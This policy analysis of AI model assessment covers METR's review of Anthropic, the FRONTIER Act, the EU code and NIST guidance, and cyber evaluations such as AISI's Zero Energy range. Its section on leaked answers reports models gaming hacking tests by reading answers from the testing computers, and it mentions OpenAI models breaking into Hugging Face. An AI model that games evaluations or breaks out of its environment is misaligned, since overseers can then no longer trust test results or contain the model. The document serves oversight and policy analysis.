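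The second review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations.

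Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The main published measure is an index that combines many benchmarks, and it rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's judgment also rested on evidence that it could not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential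 information that could speed up other developers.

Private evidence affected the result in at least two ways. Brinsa explains that scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a single jump. METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

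The public sentence contained nothing false, and Anthropic could defend it because its own estimate was under two. But most readers would not have guessed that the number was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. This is probably the best argument for letting an outsider read the private version, since a law against false statements does little about true statements that leave out the important part.

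### Terms that a statute should settle

METR got this access because Anthropic agreed to it. The July FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would make access a legal duty. A licensed verifier could demand access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. Its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. The access clause does not settle several practical matters.

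The bill requires "timely" access but doesn't give a number of days. If a verifier makes three requests in a row, each depending on the answer to the last, and the developer takes four weeks to answer each, the requests use up 12 of the 26 weeks between reports. A limit of, say, five working days for existing records would prevent most of this delay.

Access also has to begin early enough, and the start of internal use is a better trigger than public release. Brinsa considers the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees among the most useful that METR obtained, because a model can be helping to build its successor months before the public hears of it. A right of access that began at release, or in a short window before it like the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, could miss that period.

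Assessors also need enough time. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks, and the same team would have had fewer than 11 person-weeks in a 30-day window. A narrow test of hacking ability may take less time, but an assessor who also has to learn how the company works will need months, at least the first time.

Testing also takes computing. At an invented price of $300 an attempt, 1,000 attempts to catch Heron's rare attack on the grid would cost $300,000, and the assessor would have to pay again after the developer changed the safeguards. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for analysing data. It would be better for the law to require developers to supply computing up to a set limit, so that assessors do not have to ask for it as a favour.

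The right to repeat a test is of little use if the model has changed since. If Heron attacked the grid five times in 1,000 attempts before a fix and never in 1,000 afterwards, the fix has probably helped, provided the two tests were the same. Developers should therefore have to keep each tested version, its settings and the logs until the assessment is finished. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

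Where assessors work depends on how well they can protect what they learn. Anthropic now gives six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. This limits what leaves the building but lets the company see much of what the assessors do. Working elsewhere gives assessors more privacy but also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying once to reach internal data and failing. It found no sign that they had obtained anything sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

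The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require compliance auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. It would allow only reasonable precautions for licensed verifiers, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The narrower rule is sensible, because a verifier that can't take notes will struggle to write a good report. But unlike the rule for auditors, it doesn't list public safety or national security as grounds for restrictions. Under a literal reading, a developer could restrict a verifier from copying its sales forecasts but not a model's instructions for growing a pathogen. Congress should add those two grounds.

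### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can tell an assessor things their company never wrote down, such as that a test was easier than it looked or that a manager overruled the safety team. But they can also be wrong. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. One researcher said AI had let people try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. An assessor should choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager in the room, and check their answers against the records.

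Employees will be candid only if they believe it is safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

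The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the way people inside and outside the company were discussing the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

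The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to a trusted outsider. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees will probably tell assessors less than they know if they have to guess which answers could get them fired.

California's SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who spoke to a private assessor such as METR. It protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with responsibility inside the company, and a private assessor is none of these. The July FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to speak to a company's personnel, but critics have faulted it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

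Congress could close the gap by treating information given to an assessor under the Act as a protected disclosure, whatever the employee's contract says. The assessor would still have to keep the information confidential, so this would not allow trade secrets to be published. Congress could also borrow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule that once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. To meet that standard, an employer would have to be much more specific than OpenAI has been in public.

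### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publication lets other experts find mistakes and lets customers and voters see what companies are doing, but it can also help attackers or competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He has a point, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers can't tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

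The contracts behind METR's work offer some models for a statute. A veto, which Anthropic held in October, is the worst, because the public may never learn that a critical review exists. In the pilot with four companies, each company approved which of its private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. Every verifier should have the right to disclose this about redactions, because it reveals none of the company's secrets and lets readers know how much they are relying on trust.

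The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact most published reports to protect trade secrets, their methods of preventing risk, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A developer must describe and justify what it removed, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. For compliance audits, however, one clause has developers send the Under Secretary the redacted report, which conflicts with the general rule requiring an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions. Congress should make the general rule prevail and let the Under Secretary order a developer to restore material that it had no good reason to remove. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic report, says it did not examine whether the company had good reason to leave out its private evidence.

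Confidential filing with a public summary gives officials the whole report and the public a short account of it. Companies can then be frank about weaknesses they would never publish, and officials can act on the details. The danger is a summary like "not yet by a factor of 2", so the assessor should write the summary, or at least have to agree that it is fair. Legislators may also need to see more than the public does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic to obtain METR's full findings. The FRONTIER Act's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. Giving the relevant committees a right to read the confidential filings would be simpler than a subpoena.

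Full classification protects best against misuse, and suits a working cyberweapon or a method of making a pathogen deadlier. But it excludes most of the people who could spot an error. Security clearances take months and generally require citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers. Power companies might not get a usable warning either, because most of their engineers have no clearance.

One report can combine all three methods. For Heron, officials could classify the exact sequence of twenty tasks that shuts down the grid, and give grid operators an unclassified warning about which equipment to protect. The developer could file its training details confidentially. The public version could still include the number of attempts, the number of successes, the verifier's conclusion and the reason for each redaction. Once operators had fixed the equipment, officials could publish the sequence.

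## Setting the standard a model must meet

A verifier with full access to Heron might find that the model shuts down the replica grid in one attempt out of 200. The verifier needs a standard to judge whether that is acceptable. A process standard covers how the developer works, which in most AI laws so far means following its own safety framework. A performance standard is a set of tests that the model has to pass. An outcome standard limits the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

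| Standard | Example for Heron | What meeting it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The developer carries out the 200 hours of testing it promised | The company kept its promise | The tests were too easy |
| Performance | Heron shuts down the replica grid in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts | Heron passes that test under those conditions | A different attack works |
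| Outcome | The yearly chance that Heron causes a catastrophe is below a set limit | The risk is acceptable, if the estimate is right | The estimate |

Car regulators use all three kinds of standard. They inspect factories' quality controls, crash cars into walls and count deaths on the road. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so an outcome standard for AI depends on someone's estimate of the risk.

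Process standards are the easiest to enforce, because a court can compare a company's records with its promises. Performance standards give developers a clear target, and China uses them when it assesses AI services before release. But a test that covers attacks on power grids does not measure risks from pathogens, and a developer may train a model to pass the test without making it much safer. Outcome standards are closest to what legislators care about, but they are the hardest to check.

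### The FRONTIER Act's risk-benefit test

Under the outcome standard in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this standard as the benchmark for verifiers' assessments.

The bill includes no method for comparing benefits with risk. The obvious one is to multiply the cost of a catastrophe by its yearly probability. Suppose Heron provides $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion (both figures are invented). The table compares the bill's test with a fixed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year.

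| Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Risk-benefit test | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $30 billion | Fails | Fails |
| 1% | $10 billion | Passes | Fails |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | $100 million | Passes | Just meets it |

Heron passes the risk-benefit test if the probability of a catastrophe is below 2%. If the probability is 1%, the developer would still have to reduce it by a factor of 100 to meet the ceiling, however useful Heron was. Such ceilings have precedents in other dangerous industries. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

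The best argument for weighing benefits is that a ceiling can do more harm than good. If Heron's risk is 1%, banning it gives up $20 billion a year to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. Heron may also improve safety, since hospitals and power companies could use it to find flaws before attackers do. And if attackers can download a similar foreign model, a ban barely reduces the risk while still giving up much of the benefit.

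However, the more useful a model is, the more danger the bill's test allows. A model with $200 billion of yearly benefits would pass with almost a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe each year. Smaller disasters hardly affect the result. Heron could cause $2 billion of damage every year, twice the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, and still pass easily. The test also applies to each model separately. If ten companies each had a model with an independent 1% yearly risk, all ten could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10% a year.

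This test doesn't require a developer that passes to take further precautions, even cheap ones. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut Heron's risk from 1% to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion a year, but Heron passes without it. British health and safety law deals with this by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and Congress could add a similar duty.

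The bill requires only that the probability and size of a catastrophe be considered, so one verifier could give catastrophes more weight than multiplying the two would, while another might not. Two licensed verifiers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The bill already has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include common assumptions about how to value a catastrophe and which benefits to count.

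The benefits are hard to count too. They only have to be "anticipated", and the developer, which will usually know most about them, has an incentive to be optimistic. The bill does not settle whether to count a model's total benefits or only those its release adds. If Heron's much safer predecessor already provides $17 billion of the $20 billion, releasing Heron adds only $3 billion, and Heron would fail at 1% on that basis. The bill may also count benefits more fully than losses, because it defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, while much of the cost of a long blackout is lost business.

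### What happens when a model fails the test

The July bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not itself forbid a company from releasing a model that fails. The company must tell its verifier and the government how it plans to respond to recommended fixes, and it can be fined for not reporting, but the bill does not list failure to make a fix as a violation. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so much would depend on how strict they were.

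The test also affects emergencies in a way the sponsors may not have intended. A verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if the model both fails the risk-benefit test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue an emergency order based on the imminent risk alone. If a verifier decides that an extremely useful model passes the test, it therefore has no duty to report a danger that the Secretary could act on. Congress could fix this by requiring verifiers to refer every model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

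### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Heron passes at 1% and fails at 3%, so the test is useful only if somebody can tell these apart. A verifier might try by breaking the risk into steps. Suppose 20 capable groups try to use Heron against a real grid each year. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. Those that do have a 5% chance of shutting down a grid, and 10% of shutdowns become trillion-dollar catastrophes:

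20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01, or about 1% a year

If the true value of each of the three percentages is 1.5 times the estimate, the answer is about 3.4%, and Heron fails. A verifier is unlikely to know any of them that precisely, especially since attackers change their methods.

Experience would not soon show how large the risk is. Even if the annual risk of a catastrophe were 3%, there would be a 74% chance of getting through ten years without one. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 catastrophe-free years of use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. That is more honest than false precision, but a regulator cannot use those words to calculate the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

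A fixed ceiling requires estimating an even smaller probability, but it can be easier to apply to a clearly dangerous model. Heron's risk is so far above the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 that an official could reject it without knowing whether the true figure was 1% or 3%. For a model near the ceiling, the official would have the same difficulty as a verifier applying the bill's test to a model near 2%.

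When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model meets the standard, the result depends on who has to prove what. The bill requires safeguards "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which suggests that a verifier in doubt should find against the developer. Congress should state this explicitly, because a verifier that wants to keep the developer as a client will be tempted to decide in its favor.

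### Who bears the risk

Heron's benefits would go mostly to its developer and customers, but a grid failure would hurt everyone connected to the grid, including people who had never used Heron. The developer, with $6 billion of revenue over three years, could pay for only a small fraction of $1 trillion of damage.

US agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. A 1% yearly chance of that catastrophe means an average of 1,000 deaths a year, or $10 billion, and the test would accept that risk in exchange for $20 billion of benefits.

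Governments accept such trades when they build roads, but road users mostly share both the benefits and the danger. The FRONTIER Act would not require the winners to compensate the losers, or require a verifier to report who they were. A ceiling on risk protects people who gain nothing from a model, because it limits their risk however much others benefit. A legislature could use both approaches by first setting a ceiling, then weighing benefits and the cost of further precautions for models that meet it.

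### How technical standards gain legal force

Congress can write a standard into a statute, as the FRONTIER Act does with its threshold of 10^26 operations. This gives companies certainty and lets elected legislators make the choice, but they have to pass another law when the number becomes outdated. Congress can instead let a regulator set the standard. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and would have to review the requirements at least once a year.

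A law can also cite a standard written by someone else. Citing a particular edition keeps the legal duty the same even after engineering practice changes, while citing whichever edition is current lets a private committee change the duty without a vote by the legislature. The FRONTIER Act is looser and requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, but the bill doesn't name any.

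Under a presumption of compliance, a company that follows an approved standard is treated as meeting the law's requirements. It can use another method if it shows that the method is good enough. This suits a field in which better methods appear every few months, provided officials can still challenge a company that follows the standard but remains dangerous.

Even informal advice can gain legal force. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. A verifier could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct if it had met its obligations and followed all the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations. It could therefore be protected even if it knew that a recommendation it followed was weak.

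### The EU's code of practice and harmonised standards

The EU AI Act relies heavily on presumptions. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a standard, the Act presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

Until such standards exist, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can use a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission (2025), while others have to show compliance in another way. CSET suggests that the chapter sets a minimum standard of practice that may influence what governments elsewhere expect.

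The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* combines a process standard with an outcome standard whose details the developer fills in:

1. For each main risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin, in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards.
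4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Heron's developer might define a tier for models that can shut down a regional power grid without expert help. If Heron did this once in 1,000 attempts, a developer applying a sensible margin would treat it as having reached the tier, because a determined attacker would probably do better than the testers. Before release, the developer would have to give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

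Unlike the FRONTIER Act's test, the code's rule for accepting a risk does not mention benefits, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by predicting large profits. But each developer writes its own tiers, and a company with lenient tiers can accept a risk that a competitor would reject. The main check is that the AI Office receives the companies' unredacted frameworks and can compare them.

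Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to take on most of their duties in the EU on 2 August 2026, but the harmonised standards explaining how to comply had been delayed and were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

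The postponement was fair to companies that could not tell what the law required, but it also left job and loan applicants without the new protections for another 16 months. A legislature can reduce this risk by putting a few simple duties in the statute, such as testing for known dangers and keeping the results, and making them apply whether or not the detailed standards are ready.

### NIST guidance on evaluation

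In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. Its testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The centre's newer documents therefore refer to "SI" instead of AI.

The guidance covers several kinds of evaluation:

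- A January 2026 draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces, explains how to choose, run and report fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score.
- A report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) deals with the statistical uncertainty in such scores.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments.
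- A November draft covers studies of how much a model helps people do a task. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until 22 February 2027.

These documents can make assessments more consistent, but they only guide measurement, so a legislature still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on research into the reliability of AI agents and argues that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient goal for evaluation. Heron's average score would look excellent because it behaves safely in 99.5% of attempts, but it shuts down the grid in the other 0.5%.

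International guidance has similar gaps. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, leaves out red-teaming, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results. A tester found Heron's flaw by red-teaming it as an agent, and a law that made this document binding would not have required that test.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show

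ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body can check that it does these things and issue a certificate.

This is a process standard, so a certificate does not show that any model has passed a safety test or that its remaining risk is acceptable. The certificate may also cover only part of a company. Heron's developer could hold one for its customer-service division while the team that built Heron worked under different rules. Even if the certificate covered that team, the auditors would have checked that the company had a procedure for assessing risks, but might never have tested Heron. Certificates for cybersecurity management have the same limitation.

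A certificate is still useful evidence that somebody is responsible for each task and that the company keeps records. A compliance auditor could use it to avoid repeating routine checks. But a law should not accept a certificate in place of a model assessment.

### Developer-written, public and classified standards

| Standard | Main advantage | Main weakness | How it goes out of date | Useful update duty |
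|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-written | Engineers can fit it to a new model quickly | The company sets its own pass mark | A model gains an ability that the framework does not cover | Review before each major release and after incidents |
| Public | Anyone can find mistakes and compare companies | Developers can train for the test | Models learn the answers, or nearly all of them pass | Review on a fixed date and replace exposed questions |
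| Classified | Attackers and developers can't see the test | Few people can spot an error | Attack methods change, and outsiders can't tell whether the test has | Renewal every six months, with a report to Congress |

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but to update them only if they thought it appropriate. The EU code imposes a stronger duty, requiring signatories to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One possible reason is a serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, a signatory with similar agents might have had to check its own framework even if none of its agents had escaped. Each update must include a log of how and why the framework changed, and signatories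 must give the AI Office access to the updated version within five business days of confirming it.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code also wanted the Commission to review the code itself regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years gives companies some stability, but several generations of models may appear in that time. Test questions need replacing more often than the rules do. NIST has started a programme in which models do not see the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A regulator could do the same when testing for dangerous capabilities, publishing its methods and pass marks but keeping the questions secret.

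The federal testing framework of August 2026 is much more secretive. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the metrics or when companies would start using them. Secrecy is reasonable for a working attack on a power grid, but much less so for the pass mark. If officials had to renew a classified standard every six months and tell the intelligence committees what they had changed and why, people outside the agencies would at least know when the standard was out of date.

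Scheduled reviews will still miss some changes. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A statute can also require a review whenever an incident or a new kind of attack shows that a model can meet the standard and still be dangerous. The old standard should stay in force until its replacement is ready, so that companies still have a standard to meet if the committee is late.

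## Testing a model and reading the results

Once a law sets a standard, an assessor has to gather evidence about whether a model meets it. The assessor should first define the harm, then test what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold and how it behaves when it works alone. After that, the assessor judges the remaining risk and writes a decision. Testers who start with whatever tests they already have may precisely measure something irrelevant to that decision.

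### Defining the harm and who might cause it

For Heron, the harm might be a blackout that covers a whole region for more than a day. An amateur or an experienced criminal group could cause one with Heron's help. Heron could also cause one by itself while doing a legitimate maintenance job.

To learn how much Heron helps beginners, the assessor could run an uplift study, which compares people using Heron with people using only a search engine. If 12 of 40 beginners brought down the replica grid with Heron and only 2 of 40 did so with a search engine, Heron would have made a large difference. Experts might succeed about as often without Heron but take two months instead of two days, so the assessor would also have to measure time. To learn about accidents, the assessor would give Heron ordinary maintenance work and check whether it stayed within its instructions. The assessor could learn very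 little about experts or accidents from good results with beginners.

Developers already divide their testing by type of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, hacking and AI self-improvement. A statute could also require the developer to file a list of the harms and attackers it will test for before testing begins. Otherwise a developer that got a bad result could decide that the threat had never been realistic.

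### Testing what the model can do

A capability test should find the most that a model can do, because attackers will look for that too. Testers therefore remove the safeguards, write good instructions, supply suitable tools and give the model plenty of time. The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, runs its commands and stores its notes.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether 18 models could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, then closed the gap. An official who had used the first ranking to decide which models to restrict would have restricted only Claude Mythos and ignored others that were nearly as dangerous with a better harness.

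A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is much harder to interpret because the testers may have given up too early.

### Zero Energy: two OpenAI models against a hardened network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The designers planted a weakness for models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, the newest and hardest. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke in anyway.

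The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. The model had to gain control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

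GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth), with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought more time or different prompting might have helped. Most headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

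The comparison group included only those three models. AISI plans to test other companies' models later. Some press coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is different from passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long a human team would have needed to break in.

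AISI listed many limits, and they point in different directions.

| Condition of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the model can do, which is more than a member of the public could get from it |
| A router error gave the models more access than AISI intended | Made the task easier |
| Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them | Made the task easier |
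| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates | Made the task easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access and no human helper | Made the task harder |

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for an attacker who already has a foothold, which is roughly the position the router error gave the models. The test is weaker evidence about whether models can break in from outside, and AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

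AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The case for releasing the model therefore rests largely on those safeguards, which Zero Energy did not test.

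### Kimi K3: a foreign model days before its weights came out

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

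In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for incomplete attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

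UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier. That is true on average, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, and anyone who runs the weights at home can make as many attempts as they can afford.

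The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability came from the V8 test alone. The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a planted route. The institutes stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and a model that uses many tokens per step would reach that limit after fewer steps.

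This kind of comparison still helps people who defend networks by indicating how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a given ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put its general ability about eight months behind the leading American models. If gaps of four to eight months persisted, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra some time between March and July 2027. This estimate is rough, but a power company can still use it for planning.

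### Leaked answers and outgrown tests

A model can pass a hacking test by finding the answer instead of working it out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Researchers checked each of the 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they looked up published solutions or read the answers from the computers that ran the test.

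The strictest instructions not to cheat, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from one popular hacking test, so legislators should not assume that assessors will notice cheating unless they look for it.

Cheating makes a model look better at the tested skill than it is. But when a model breaks into the testing equipment to read the answers, the attempt is also evidence about its conduct, and an assessor who deletes the attempt loses that evidence. Assessors should read the records of successful attempts and keep some questions private. CAISI's nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 included two unpublished question sets.

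Tests also become too easy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By August, four publicly available American models had completed it, and in November two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Once every strong model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is the most dangerous or how much further each could go.

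The AI Security Institute measures AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a task would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, a test that takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, will be obsolete by the time it is ready if its tasks are twice as long as those the best model could complete when work began.

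One remedy is to include tasks that no model can yet do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so Irregular will be able to see when a later model starts to solve them.

### Testing the safeguards

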